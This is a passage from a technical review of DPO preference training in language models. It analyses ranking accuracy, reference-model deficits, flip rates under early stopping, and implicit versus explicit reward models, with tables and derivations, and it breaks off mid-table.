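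Every pair starts at a loss of 0.693. The losses in the first three rows are all higher, so training moved these pairs in the wrong direction. The VPN pair's loss of 3.05 corresponds to an implicit reward margin of about −3.0, which at β = 0.1 means the policy margin fell by about 30. The weight on the pair had risen to 0.95, nearly its maximum, so a fading gradient cannot explain why it stayed misranked. Updates from other pairs must have outweighed its own.

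Length may explain this result too. DPO often lowers the log-probabilities of both answers in a pair. If it lowered them by an average of 0.17 per token, an answer of 180 tokens would lose about 30, while "You're welcome." would lose less than 1. The margin would fall by about the observed amount even if the model learned nothing about VPN advice.

The last three rows are pairs that Chen and colleagues classify as easy to flip, because the reference model only slightly favours the rejected answer. At β = 0.1, the average losses on the receptionist and Austria pairs are well below the threshold. In the Austria pair, the rejected answer repeats the user's question, so the label is easy to defend. The piano pair did not improve, although it has the smallest deficit in the table. Its preferred answer suggests that the user "call it a dumpster fire piano", and its rejected answer warns about injury,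 so the label is questionable. A pair with a small deficit can flip while its loss is still high, but the small deficit doesn't show that training on the whole dataset moves the model towards a flip.

The paper also lists three pairs that the reference model supposedly ranks correctly, by margins so large that they are hard to believe. The largest is 675.9, for a question about twice-baked potatoes. The rejected answer is "What is a twice-baked potato?", which is about ten tokens long. Even if the preferred answer had a probability of 1, those ten tokens would need an average log-probability of about −68. Guessing uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would give −10.8 per token.

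The other two margins, 562.1 and 522.5, fail the same check because their rejected answers have only about 20 and 30 words. The printed text may not match the text that produced the numbers. The VPN figure passes because 457.6 over about 180 tokens is 2.5 per token, which is ordinary for a model of this size.

### Actual and idealised accuracy on AlpacaFarm

Chen and colleagues compared the ranking accuracy of the four preference-tuned models with their idealised ranking accuracy, the accuracy a policy would have if it perfectly optimised the DPO or RLHF objective. They call the difference the alignment gap. Developers do not always publish β, so they used five values (0.01, 0.1, 1, 5 and 10) and reported the minimum, median and maximum results.

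| Model | Summed, actual | Summed, idealised median (range) | Normalised, actual | Normalised, idealised median (range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr DPO | 42% | 99% (90–100%) | 54% | 98% (86–100%) |
| Llama 2 Chat | 40% | 99% (91–100%) | 53% | 97% (87–100%) |
| Tulu 2 DPO | 42% | 99% (91–100%) | 53% | 97% (87–100%) |
| Gemma IT | 40% | 93% (67–100%) | 54% | 73% (73–97%) |

The gaps to the median range from 19 points (Gemma, normalised) to 59 points (Llama 2 Chat, summed). Zephyr's gaps are 44 and 57 points.

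The Gemma row may be mislabelled. Its actual accuracies match the full results for the pretrained Gemma 7B (53.6% and 40.4%), not those for Gemma-7B-IT (55.6% and 39.1%). With the Gemma-7B-IT figures, the smallest gap would be about 17 points. This would change little beyond the lower end of the range reported in the paper.

The idealised figures depend heavily on the approximations. With four raters, a pair without a tie has either a three-to-one or a unanimous vote, and Chen and colleagues treat a unanimous vote as 99.9% agreement. The optimal policy would raise the margin by these amounts:

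| Vote | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three to one | 110 | 11 | 1.1 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Unanimous | 691 | 69 | 6.9 | 1.4 | 0.69 |

A larger β always gives a smaller shift, so the minimum idealised accuracy should come from β = 10 and the median from β = 1. The summed figures for both are probably too high. The Zephyr SFT model ranks 41.5% of the AlpacaFarm pairs correctly by summed log-probability. If it is the reference, reaching 90% at β = 10 would require nearly half of all pairs to have a log-probability deficit below 0.69, meaning that the rejected answer is less than twice as likely as the preferred one. Log-probability margins between whole answers are usually much larger, with a standard deviation of nearly 47 in Yang and colleagues' data.

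A ceiling close to 100% is more credible at β = 0.01, which Yuan and colleagues took from Zephyr's DPO configuration. At that value, even a three-to-one vote raises the margin enough to reverse all but the largest deficits.

The normalised figures have a different problem. The formula for the optimal policy applies to probabilities of whole answers, but Chen and colleagues use length-normalised probabilities in it and leave the shift unchanged. For two answers of 200 tokens each, a unanimous vote at β = 1 raises the summed margin by 6.9, or about 0.035 per token. The normalised calculation adds the full 6.9 to the difference between the averages, which is enough to reverse almost any ranking. Zephyr's median of 98% is therefore the optimum for a loss that uses average log-probabilities, rather than the sums used in standard DPO.

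An even more basic difficulty is that the idealised policy has optimised its objective on the AlpacaFarm pairs, with the votes of all four raters, while there is no sign that the four real models trained on those pairs. Part of the gap may come from DPO failing to optimise its objective, but another part comes from the pairs being new to the models. Separating the two would require computing the idealised accuracy on a model's own training pairs, with its real reference model and β, and with several votes per pair.

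Chen and colleagues also report results that include pairs with evenly split votes. On such a pair, they count a model as correct only if the two answers' probabilities differ by less than 0.01. Applied literally, this rule would count every tied pair as correct under the summed score, because whole answers almost always have probabilities far below 0.01. Yet accuracy under the summed score falls to between 34% and 36%, about what it would be if every tied pair counted as wrong. The code may have compared log-probabilities instead. The idealised figures are the same with and without ties, so the larger gaps between idealised and measured accuracy when ties are included are not a fair comparison.

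None of this changes the actual accuracies, which don't depend on β, the exact proportions of the votes or the formula. After length normalisation, the four models rank AlpacaFarm pairs only slightly better than chance. But the table cannot show that perfect DPO training would have raised their accuracy to 98%.

### Llama 3 and Qwen2.5

A stronger reference model should make fewer ranking errors. Yuan and colleagues later calculated reference margins for three versions of Llama-3-8B on the full UltraFeedback training split, about 61,000 pairs. One was the pretrained model, and another had supervised fine-tuning on chat data. They trained the third further with SimPO, which compares average log-probabilities directly, without a reference model.

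The stronger references made fewer errors, and their margins shifted towards the preferred answers. But even the SimPO model misranked about 45% of pairs. This is close to the 45.5% that Yang and colleagues reported for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which probably also consists mostly of misranked pairs. Better references alone therefore leave many pairs that DPO's implicit reward can rank correctly while the policy still misranks them.

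These margins are sums, so part of the 45% is again likely to come from length. SimPO trains on per-token averages, which does not directly push the sums into the right order. *AMaPO* (Deng, Feng and Lei, 2025) reports a ranking accuracy of 78% on UltraFeedback for a SimPO-trained Llama-3-8B, whereas Yuan and colleagues' figures imply about 55%. Both teams began with supervised fine-tuning on the same chat dataset. Different test pairs may explain some of the difference, but dividing by length probably explains more.

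Deng and colleagues define ranking accuracy by the policy's likelihoods, as Chen and colleagues do. They also use the score inside each method's loss as a substitute, and argue that for most methods it has the same sign as the difference in log-likelihood between the two answers. For SimPO, which averages log-likelihood over tokens, this is guaranteed only when both answers have the same length.

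The results for DPO vary almost as much. Yuan and colleagues trained the supervised Llama-3-8B with DPO and found a final ranking accuracy of 55.9% on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, about the same as their SimPO reference had on the training pairs. Deng and colleagues report 64.7% for DPO with a very similar recipe. For the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, they report 79% and 82%. In those runs, the model wrote five answers to each prompt, and a reward model picked the best and worst for training. Answers from a single model may be easier to compare fairly than answers from several, but the starting model changed along with the data, so these results can't separate their effects.

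Deng and colleagues also tested the models on RM-Bench, a benchmark that separates the quality of an answer's content from its style. The four DPO models, two based on Llama 3 and two on Mistral, gave these results:

| Style of the preferred answer | Accuracy of the DPO models |
|---|---|
| Better than the rejected answer's | 89.6–91.6% |
| The same | 55.4–58.7% |
| Worse | 12.9–18.7% |

The models follow style so closely that they nearly always rank a pair correctly when style agrees with content and incorrectly when it doesn't. When style is equal, they rank content only slightly better than chance. These accuracies average between 53% and 56%, which resembles the familiar near-chance result, although the models are not guessing.

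The direction of this effect is odd for a score based on summed log-probabilities, because answers with better style tend to be longer and have more formatting, which should make them less probable. The benchmark scores may therefore come from length-normalised probabilities or implicit rewards. They are good evidence that style can dominate a DPO model's scores, but they should not be compared directly with Chen and colleagues' accuracies, which use summed log-probabilities.

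The most recent measurements are by Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*. They took prompts from UltraFeedback, collected five answers to each from models of varying ability, and ranked the answers with a reward model. They then used Spearman correlation to compare that ranking with the order given by length-normalised log-probabilities. The correlation is 1 for the same order, 0 for no relation and −1 for the reverse order.

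One study compared standard DPO with ranked methods on three models. Before preference training, the correlation was 0.031 for Qwen2.5-0.5B, −0.043 for the second model and 0.439 for the third. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, pairwise accuracy was 51.6% at a correlation of 0.031 and 56.7% at 0.165. By extrapolation, the third model probably ranked about two-thirds of pairs correctly before preference training.

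That is much better than Chen and colleagues' models did on most datasets, but the task was also easier. Haldar and colleagues kept only rankings in which the reward model's scores were clearly separated. The answers also came from models of different ability, so a good language model might do well just by assigning higher probability to the stronger models' writing, as seems to happen on Synthetic Instruct.

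Standard DPO then raised the correlation from 0.031 to 0.100 for Qwen2.5-0.5B and from −0.043 to 0.042 for the second model. The third model could already rank these answers almost as well before DPO, and its correlation rose only from 0.439 to 0.448.

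## Training runs that follow each pair

Most released models don't come with a list of the pairs they trained on, which makes it hard to tell how DPO changed their rankings. Chen and colleagues therefore trained their own models and checked the same training pairs throughout each run. DPO corrected few of the pairs the reference model had misranked until long after the model began to overfit.

### Nine runs on HH-RLHF

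They trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, with three random seeds for each model. Supervised fine-tuning came first and DPO second. They held out half of the test set for choosing hyperparameters, searched with one seed per model, and reused the best settings for the other two seeds. The search for the DPO stage covered these values:

| Model | Learning rates | Batch sizes | β | Epochs |
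|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Four, from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵ | 32, 64, 128 | 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 | 5 |
| Pythia 2.8B | The same four | 32, 64 | 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 | 5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 10⁻⁷, 10⁻⁶ | 32, 64 | 0.1 | 1 |

Llama 2 was trained for only one epoch (one pass through the training data) because of the compute required, so only the GPT-2 and Pythia runs can show what happens when DPO continues long after overfitting begins.

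To follow individual pairs, Chen and colleagues drew a random sample of 1,000 from the training data. During training they repeatedly sorted these pairs into four groups, according to whether the reference model and the current policy ranked them correctly. The definitions of the groups already restrict the loss, with $c$ again standing for the reference model's deficit on a misranked pair:

| Reference ranking | Policy ranking | Loss on the pair |
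|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Can be above or below 0.693 |
| Right | Wrong | Always above 0.693 |
| Wrong | Right | At or below $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$ |
| Wrong | Wrong | Above $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$ |

The two middle groups are empty when DPO starts, and pairs enter them only when their ranking flips.

### Few flips before overfitting

Chen and colleagues' main figure comes from one Pythia 2.8B run. When validation loss was lowest, fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model misranked had flipped to the correct order. By then, the loss had fallen steadily and the implicit reward margins had grown, mostly on pairs that were correctly ranked from the start. The pairs that stayed misranked also improved, but not enough to flip.

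The pretrained Pythia 2.8B ranks 46.6% of HH-RLHF training pairs correctly by summed log-probability, and supervised fine-tuning changes ranking accuracy little. The fine-tuned model therefore probably misranked about 530 of the 1,000 tracked pairs, and fewer than 53 of these flipped to the correct order. Ranking accuracy could have risen by at most about 5 points, to 52%, even if no correctly ranked pair had flipped the other way.

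Ranking accuracy rose substantially, but only long after the validation loss began to increase. The network and the loss can therefore correct many of these rankings, given enough passes through the data. This counts against Chen and colleagues' claim that mild reference errors can make correction virtually impossible, at least for many of the pairs in their sample.

Most of the GPT-2 and Pythia models had trained on each pair only once when they reached their lowest validation loss. If a pair had flipped by then, much of its improvement came from updates on other pairs. The flip rate at this checkpoint therefore largely measures how well the preferences generalise from one pair to another. It is less informative about whether DPO can correct a pair by training on it repeatedly.

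Length probably also keeps some pairs misranked, as with the VPN pair. Chen and colleagues note that the hardest pairs to learn are much longer than the easy ones.

### How early stopping limits flips

Stopping at the lowest validation loss may itself keep flips rare, because this loss punishes large margins on wrongly ranked pairs. Suppose that the implicit reward ranks 70% of held-out pairs correctly, with a margin of $u$ on those pairs and $-u$ on the rest. The average validation loss is

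$$-0.7\log\sigma(u) - 0.3\log\sigma(-u)$$

The loss is lowest when $\sigma(u) = 0.7$, which gives $u = 0.847$ and a loss of 0.611. If training continues until $u$ is 2, the loss rises to 0.727, which is higher than before training, although the implicit reward still ranks 70% of the pairs correctly. Validation loss can therefore rise because the margins have become too large, even if no more pairs are ranked incorrectly.

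At β = 0.1, an implicit reward margin of 0.847 is a shift of only 8.47 in the policy margin. We can estimate how many flips this would cause if we assume that training pairs behave like held-out pairs after a single epoch, and that the direction of the shift does not depend on the reference margin. We also assume that reference margins are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 46.69, the value Yang and colleagues measured for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

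| β | Shift at the lowest validation loss | Misranked pairs that become right | Correct pairs that become wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 84.7 | 65% | 28% |
| 0.1 | 8.47 | 10% | 4% |
| 1 | 0.85 | 1% | 0.4% |

The 10% flip rate at β = 0.1 is close to the result for Pythia. The match may be a coincidence, since the spread of margins comes from another model and dataset, and the search for Pythia covered four values of β. But the calculation shows that the flip rate can be this low even if DPO has no special difficulty with misranked pairs, just because the margins between whole answers are large and training stops while the shifts are still small.

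According to the table, the flip rate should also depend strongly on β. If the reference model ranks half of the pairs correctly, the policy would end up ranking about 69% correctly at β = 0.01 and 53% at β = 0.1. Yuan and colleagues, who chose β from these two values, got 55.9% on held-out UltraFeedback pairs. Real runs at a low β may stop long before their margins shift by 85, for example because the learning rate is small or the run lasts only one epoch.

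### Reference deficit against loss

Chen and colleagues also plotted the tracked pairs for all nine runs at the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. The horizontal axis is the reference model's deficit, which is negative when the reference ranks the pair correctly. The vertical axis is the pair's DPO loss, and each point's colour shows whether the policy ranks the pair correctly. A dashed curve marks the threshold $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$.

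Pairs below the curve are in the right order and pairs above it are in the wrong order. This would hold for any trained model, because the threshold follows from the definition of the loss, so it does not test the theory. The runs do show that most of the correctly ranked pairs are ones the reference model already ranked correctly, and that few pairs with a positive deficit have fallen below the curve.

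These plots are broader evidence for the main result than the 10% figure, since they cover three models with three seeds each. They don't replace a table of flip rates, which would let readers compare the models.

### Pairs that became wrong

Some pairs went from correct to incorrect. Contrary to the general improvement, their implicit reward margin fell and their loss rose. Suppose a pair starts with a reference margin of +3 and ends with a policy margin of −1. At β = 0.1, its loss is 0.913 and its weight in the gradient has risen from 0.50 to 0.60. DPO therefore gives more weight to an error that training introduced than to one the reference model already had.

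Updates on other pairs must have pushed the margin down. Im and Li (2024), in *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*, show how this can happen in a simple case. A model answers Yes or No to statements about several behaviours, and DPO trains only the output layer. For behaviour $i$, let $b_i$ be the average internal representation of the statements that should get a Yes, minus the average for those that should get a No. The first update is proportional to the mean of these vectors over all $m$ behaviours:

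$$\bar b = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} b_i$$

This update changes the average margin for behaviour $i$ in proportion to the dot product $\bar b \cdot b_i$. A behaviour improves quickly if its vector is long and points the same way as the others. If the dot product is negative, the behaviour's average margin falls, even though training on that behaviour's pairs alone would raise it. When Im and Li trained on two behaviours at once, the loss fell faster for the one with the higher dot product, including when they trained all of the model's parameters.

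Chatbot answers are far more varied than Yes and No, so the formula does not apply to them directly. The same kind of conflict could still explain why some pairs in HH-RLHF get worse. It also suggests that pairs with unusual preferences are the most likely to lose a correct ranking.

### The measurement in the SimPO paper

Meng and colleagues measured the mismatch between implicit reward and likelihood in a Mistral 7B model fine-tuned on chat data and then trained with DPO on UltraFeedback. Almost half of the training pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly were ranked wrongly by average log-probability.

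Yuan and colleagues later described this result as the two orderings agreeing only about 50% of the time. Agreement is a slightly different quantity, because two orderings also agree when both are wrong. The difference is small if the implicit reward ranks most training pairs correctly. For example, if it ranked 90% of pairs correctly, and 52% of those also had the correct likelihood order, the overall agreement would be between 47% and 57%.

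The measurement was taken only after training, so we can't tell from it how many pairs flipped. If the fine-tuned Mistral model ranked about half of the pairs correctly and DPO changed none of the rankings, the likelihood order would still be right for about half of the pairs, whatever the implicit reward had learned. Many flips in both directions could produce the same result. Comparing each pair's likelihood order before and after DPO would distinguish the two cases.

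Dividing by length also makes this result hard to compare with the Pythia runs, which used sums. DPO seems to have made the Mistral model's average log-probability more favourable to long answers. On held-out data, the rank correlation between an answer's length and its average log-probability was 0.59 after DPO and 0.34 after SimPO. Meng and colleagues describe the SimPO value as similar to the one for the fine-tuned model before preference training. Some flips under this score may therefore come from length alone.

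### Newer models and other datasets

Nobody seems to have repeated the flip count on a newer model or a different dataset. Liu and colleagues, for example, cite the original result to motivate their modified loss. Chen and colleagues list their use of a single dataset as a limitation and attribute it to computing costs. They still expect the result to generalise because their theory does not depend on the data. The theory gives the threshold for any dataset, but the number of pairs that reach it depends on the spread of the reference margins, on β and on the length of training.

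The closest work on newer models is *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* by Gao, Li and colleagues (2025). They followed 300 held-out UltraFeedback pairs through 40 DPO runs, training each of four models (2 to 9 billion parameters) on ten subsets of the training data. For each pair they recorded the learned step, the first training step after which the implicit reward margin stayed above 0.4.

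The models learned the pairs in much the same order across runs, despite different training data and random seeds, so a pair's difficulty seems fairly stable. But this is only how hard it is for the implicit reward to rank the pair correctly. Reversing the reference model's wrong ranking also requires a shift larger than that model's deficit. An easy pair can therefore stay misranked if its deficit is too large, and a pair with a tiny deficit may never improve, like the piano pair.

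Gao and colleagues used β = 0.01 in their main experiments. If they used it here too, a learned pair's policy margin had risen by more than 40, so the policy could still misrank the pair only if its deficit was also above 40. With the spread of margins assumed earlier, about 60% of misranked pairs have deficits below 40, so flips may have been much more common in these runs than in the Pythia run. Counting them would directly test how much β matters.

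They also tested whether the difficult pairs simply had wrong labels. On a smaller dataset, they reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs, but training on those pairs still lowered Mistral 7B's win rate. They conclude that mislabelling is not the main cause of difficulty. The test rules out that nearly all the hard labels were wrong, but not that about half were, because reversing the whole group would then have replaced one set of errors with another of the same size.

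*Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) examines which pairs change most when a model goes through DPO twice, with a different objective each time. It divides evaluation pairs into quarters by their margin after the first stage. On UltraFeedback, the second stage mainly improved the pairs with the highest margins. On a safety dataset, after training for harmlessness and then for helpfulness, the harmlessness margin improved by 0.032 in the lowest quarter and 0.151 in the highest. This resembles the Pythia run, where margins also grew most on pairs that were already right. In some other settings, however, the pairs with the highest margins worsened most.

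### Training on reversed labels

Reversing the labels could show whether flips are difficult in general or only in the usual setting. Im and Li did this with Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. In their main experiments, the model again answered Yes or No to statements that fit or contradict a persona, such as openness to new experiences. They trained both the original model and a copy that had already been through DPO with the correct labels on the reversed labels.

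The loss fell much faster for the model that had already been through DPO. Im and Li attribute this to changes DPO made in the model's internal representations. After the first round, the two kinds of statement lie further apart and each kind forms a tighter cluster, so a single update can move a whole cluster together.

They report losses, not rankings, but a modest fall in the loss is probably enough to flip a ranking here. Each answer is a single word, so length doesn't affect the ranking and the margins are likely to be small. They used β = 0.01. If the starting model is also the reference and gives the now-rejected answer 148 times the probability of the preferred one (a log-probability deficit of 5), the ranking flips once the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.668. Flips therefore seem easy when answers are short, β is low and the pairs all push the model in a similar direction.

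Im and Li also trained on HH-RLHF with its labels reversed, and found that the early steps mostly undid the earlier alignment. This result is weaker evidence about flips, because a margin can move back without changing sign. If correct labels had raised the example pair's margin from −10 to −6, reversed labels could return it to −10 without ever changing the ranking. Undoing a shift that DPO made is also easier than overturning a large preference from the original model.

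A more direct test would be to reverse every label in HH-RLHF, train from the usual reference model, and count how many rankings flip among the pairs whose original labels that model agreed with. The simplified calculation above predicts about the same flip rate as with the true labels. A much higher rate would mean that the true preferences are unusually hard to learn, while a similar rate would suggest that flips are rare because of large margins and early stopping. No published run seems to include this count.

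Other experiments reverse only some of the labels, to imitate careless raters. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) reversed 20% or 40% of the UltraFeedback labels, and DPO did worse than a variant that estimates which labels are reversed. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with three increasing shares of reversed labels, and DPO's win rate against models trained on clean labels fell to 45.9%, then 41.7%, then 34.5%. Neither experiment counted how many training pairs changed order, but the falling win rates show that the labels affect what a model writes, even if few pairs do change.

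## Experiments comparing implicit and explicit reward models

A DPO model can rank nearly all of its training pairs correctly by implicit reward and still rank new pairs poorly. An explicit reward model trained on the same data usually does better on new pairs, especially when the answers come from an unfamiliar source. The implicit reward has matched or beaten the explicit model mainly on code, some mathematics, and answers that differ by only a word or two.

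In these comparisons, an explicit reward model's accuracy is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score. For DPO, accuracy means implicit reward accuracy unless the text mentions the policy's own ranking.

### Familiar and unfamiliar datasets

In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained implicit and explicit reward models from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. For training data, they used UltraFeedback, HH-RLHF or votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two chatbots' answers. They tested each model on held-out pairs from its own dataset and on five other datasets, with three random seeds.

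| Starting model | Training data | Own dataset, implicit | Own dataset, explicit | Other datasets, implicit | Other datasets, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Arena | 74.6% | 75.3% | 59.2% | 62.2% |
| Gemma 2B | HH-RLHF | 70.8% | 70.8% | 59.7% | 64.1% |
| Gemma 2B | UltraFeedback | 74.8% | 77.5% | 62.0% | 65.6% |
| Gemma 7B | Arena | 81.2% | 79.1% | 64.3% | 65.3% |
| Gemma 7B | HH-RLHF | 75.3% | 71.7% | 66.3% | 68.3% |
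| Gemma 7B | UltraFeedback | 79.9% | 82.5% | 67.7% | 69.0% |
| Mistral 7B | Arena | 81.1% | 78.8% | 62.6% | 64.6% |
| Mistral 7B | HH-RLHF | 70.7% | 72.3% | 63.2% | 68.1% |
| Mistral 7B | UltraFeedback | 81.7% | 81.6% | 66.4% | 69.2% |

The implicit and explicit reward models are about equally accurate on the datasets they were trained on. Both average close to 77%, and the explicit model was more accurate in 52% of the comparisons. On other datasets, the explicit model was more accurate in over 90% of the comparisons. Lin and colleagues report that under distribution shift, the implicit reward's accuracy was lower by 3% on average and by 7% at most.

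Performance depends far more on whether the data is familiar than on which kind of reward model is used. Averaged over the table, scores fall by about 10 points for the explicit model and about 13 for the implicit reward when the dataset changes.

The last two columns average over five test sets, which hides some exceptions. For Gemma 2B, the explicit model scored higher in 11 of the 15 comparisons. After training on Arena, the implicit reward was about a point better on UltraFeedback and on Nectar, another chat dataset with GPT-4 labels. After training on HH-RLHF, the implicit reward was 5 points worse on Nectar.

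Lin and colleagues also tested the effects of new answers and new prompts separately. In one test, they kept the UltraFeedback prompts but had Llama 3 8B write new answers. In another, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. The implicit reward did worse than the explicit reward model in both tests, so either change can cause a deficit.

The DPO models were trained for two epochs and the explicit model for one, which complicates the comparison. Lin and colleagues chose these settings because they gave the best accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs. The second epoch may have fitted the DPO models more closely to the dataset they were trained on. In the search for settings, DPO reached 80.0% accuracy after one epoch and 80.5% after two, so using one epoch for both would have lowered DPO's held-out accuracy only slightly.

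The deficit matters in iterative DPO, where a reward model labels the policy's own answers for further training. Lin and colleagues had Gemma 2B write eight answers to each prompt, took the highest- and lowest-scoring as a new pair, and ran DPO again. They compared the results with GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, using the length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's preference for long answers.

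| Model that scores the answers | Before training | After ordinary DPO | After one further round | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward model | 5.88% | 10.09% | 13.56% | 13.86% |
| Implicit reward | 5.88% | 10.09% | 11.02% | 11.13% |

The two further rounds added 3.8 points with the explicit model and 1.0 with the implicit reward. Accuracy may not be the only reason for the difference. The implicit reward comes from the same DPO run as the policy whose outputs it labels, so its labels may repeat the policy's mistakes. Each condition also has only one figure, so the variation between runs is unknown.

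### The summarisation runs

An earlier comparison matched the training more closely. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,858 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, with four seeds per size. They trained the explicit reward models and the DPO models for one pass over the pairs, in the same order and with the same learning rate, using β = 0.05 for DPO. The explicit models had validation accuracies of 62.8%, 66.9% and 68.9%, from smallest to largest, and DPO's implicit reward was less accurate at all three sizes.

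This looks like a deficit on familiar data, which Lin and colleagues did not find on average, but many of the validation summaries have unfamiliar authors. The validation pairs come from 241 pairings of summary writers (mostly models), compared with 47 in the training set. Using the same learning rate for both types of model may also have favoured one of them, since Lin and colleagues searched for the best rates and chose one five times higher for explicit models than for DPO.

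Huang and colleagues suspected three causes. First, an explicit model is trained on a single score at the end of the answer, whereas DPO's loss involves every token. Second, DPO's loss contains β. Third, DPO has to shift the probabilities of many tokens to change a reward by much, while an explicit model can make the same change through its final linear layer.

Later experiments by Razin and colleagues count against the first two suspicions. They built an explicit reward model that averages the network's representations over all the tokens of an answer, and it still did better than the implicit reward. Raising or lowering β did not change the pattern either. Their own explanation is closer to the third suspicion, because both start from the fact that the implicit reward is computed from token probabilities.

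### RewardBench scores of released models

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) scored more than 80 released models on response pairs with a checked right answer, using the implicit reward for DPO models. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Type | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Prior Sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | Implicit | 97.5% | 56.1% | 73.3% | 71.8% | 47.7% |
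| Tulu 2 DPO 70B | Implicit | 97.5% | 60.5% | 83.9% | 74.1% | 52.8% |
| Zephyr 7B beta | Implicit | 95.3% | 62.7% | 61.0% | 77.9% | 52.2% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Explicit | 96.9% | 58.1% | 87.1% | 77.0% | 75.3% |
| Starling-RM-34B | Explicit | 96.9% | 57.2% | 88.2% | 88.5% | 71.4% |

Zephyr and RM-Mistral, which both started from Mistral 7B, score similarly on ordinary chat and reasoning. Zephyr scores higher on Chat Hard, which contains trick questions and subtly wrong answers, but much lower on safety and on Prior Sets, the test sets of older preference datasets such as HH-RLHF and Stanford Human Preferences.

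The implicit reward's near-chance scores on Prior Sets are similar to the policy accuracies that Chen and colleagues measured on the same kind of data. So for these released models, ranking by the implicit reward instead of the policy does not reveal hidden information about older human preferences.

Some explicit models had an advantage because they had trained on the matching training sets. The Starling models had not, as Lambert and colleagues point out, but still did well. The finished models compared here also differ in data and training recipes, so the 3-point deficit in Lin and colleagues' runs is a better estimate of the effect of reward model type than the 20-point gaps here.

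### Why the implicit reward follows tokens

Razin and colleagues trace the difference to how a single training step changes the score of an answer outside the training data. To simplify the analysis, they keep the network's internal representations fixed and train only the last layer, which outputs the score in an explicit model and turns a representation into token probabilities in DPO.

Write $h_{x,y}$ for the representation of a prompt and answer. After a small step on a training pair, the explicit score of another answer $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$ changes in proportion to

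$$\big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\; h_{x,y_w} - h_{x,y_l} \big\rangle$$

The score rises if the new answer's representation aligns more closely with the preferred answer's than with the rejected answer's. The wording affects the score only through the representation. Language models tend to give similar representations to text with similar meanings, so a preference learned on one phrasing can carry over to another.

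For the implicit reward, the change is a sum over every token of the new answer paired with every token of the training answers. Each term multiplies the similarity of the two contexts by a coefficient. Let $a$ be the token in the new answer, $b$ the token in the training answer, and $p_a$ and $p_b$ the model's next-token distributions at those two positions. The coefficient is

$$\rho = \mathbb{1}[a=b] - p_b(a) - p_a(b) + \sum_v p_a(v)\,p_b(v)$$

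Terms from the preferred answer count positively and terms from the rejected answer negatively.

Suppose that "yes" and "sure" each have a 40% chance at both positions, with the other 20% spread thinly over the rest of the vocabulary. If the preferred answer contains "yes", the coefficient is +0.52 for a new answer with "yes" and −0.48 for a new answer with "sure". The two words are alternatives for the same position, so raising the probability of one lowers the probability of the other. A training step meant to reward agreement can therefore lower the reward for an answer that agrees in different words.

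The effect is easiest to see with one-word answers. Im and Li (2024), in *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*, also analyse training of the last layer, and find that the implicit reward margin of a new pair changes at a rate proportional to

$$\sum_i \sigma(-r_i)\,\big(\tilde y_w - \tilde y_l\big)^{\!\top}\big(y_{w,i} - y_{l,i}\big)\; g(\tilde x)^{\!\top} g(x_i)$$

Here $r_i$ is the current implicit reward margin on training pair $i$, $g(x)$ is the representation of a prompt, and each answer is a vector with a 1 for its token and 0 for all others. The product of the two answer differences is 2 if the new pair has the same preferred and rejected tokens as the training pair, −2 if they are swapped, and 0 if the two pairs have no token in common.

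As in their other study, Im and Li use Yes-or-No answers, so only the prompts in new pairs are unfamiliar. They prove that in this setting the implicit reward ranks new pairs correctly with high probability, even after a limited number of training steps. The result holds under conditions on how many behaviours the data includes and how similar the responses are.

By contrast, Razin and colleagues prove that the implicit reward never separates two answers if neither answer's token appears in the training data, because the product is always zero. Its accuracy on such pairs stays at exactly 50%, counting ties as half. The explicit model can rank these pairs correctly if the representations separate good answers from bad ones.

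On those pairs, the policy margin also stays equal to the reference margin, so DPO would never reverse a wrong ranking. The effect should be weaker in practice, because real answers share most of their vocabulary and real training also changes the representations.

### Paraphrases and translations

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained small models to agree with statements from a personality dataset. They wrote four agreeing answers, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four disagreeing ones, such as "My judgement: no". Both kinds of reward model ranked these answers perfectly, even for new statements. When the answers were replaced with paraphrases, such as "My response would be absolutely" and "I lean toward nope", the explicit models still ranked them perfectly, but the implicit reward was right only 2% of the time.

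An accuracy of 2% means that the implicit reward had almost completely reversed the preference, possibly because of how the answers begin. Half of the original disagreeing answers begin with "My", so training must have made that opening less likely. Both agreeing paraphrases also begin with "My", while both disagreeing ones begin with "I", which opens none of the original answers. If the first word explains the reversal, the experiment is an example of a token cue, but other paraphrases could give a very different accuracy.

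The larger experiment used six models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, each with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Razin and colleagues trained them on either 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs or 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a dataset of right and wrong solutions to mathematics problems. GPT-4.1 paraphrased the UltraFeedback test answers and translated them into French and Spanish.

| Test pairs | Trained on UltraFeedback: explicit | Implicit | Trained on RewardMATH: explicit | Implicit |
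|---|---|---|---|---|
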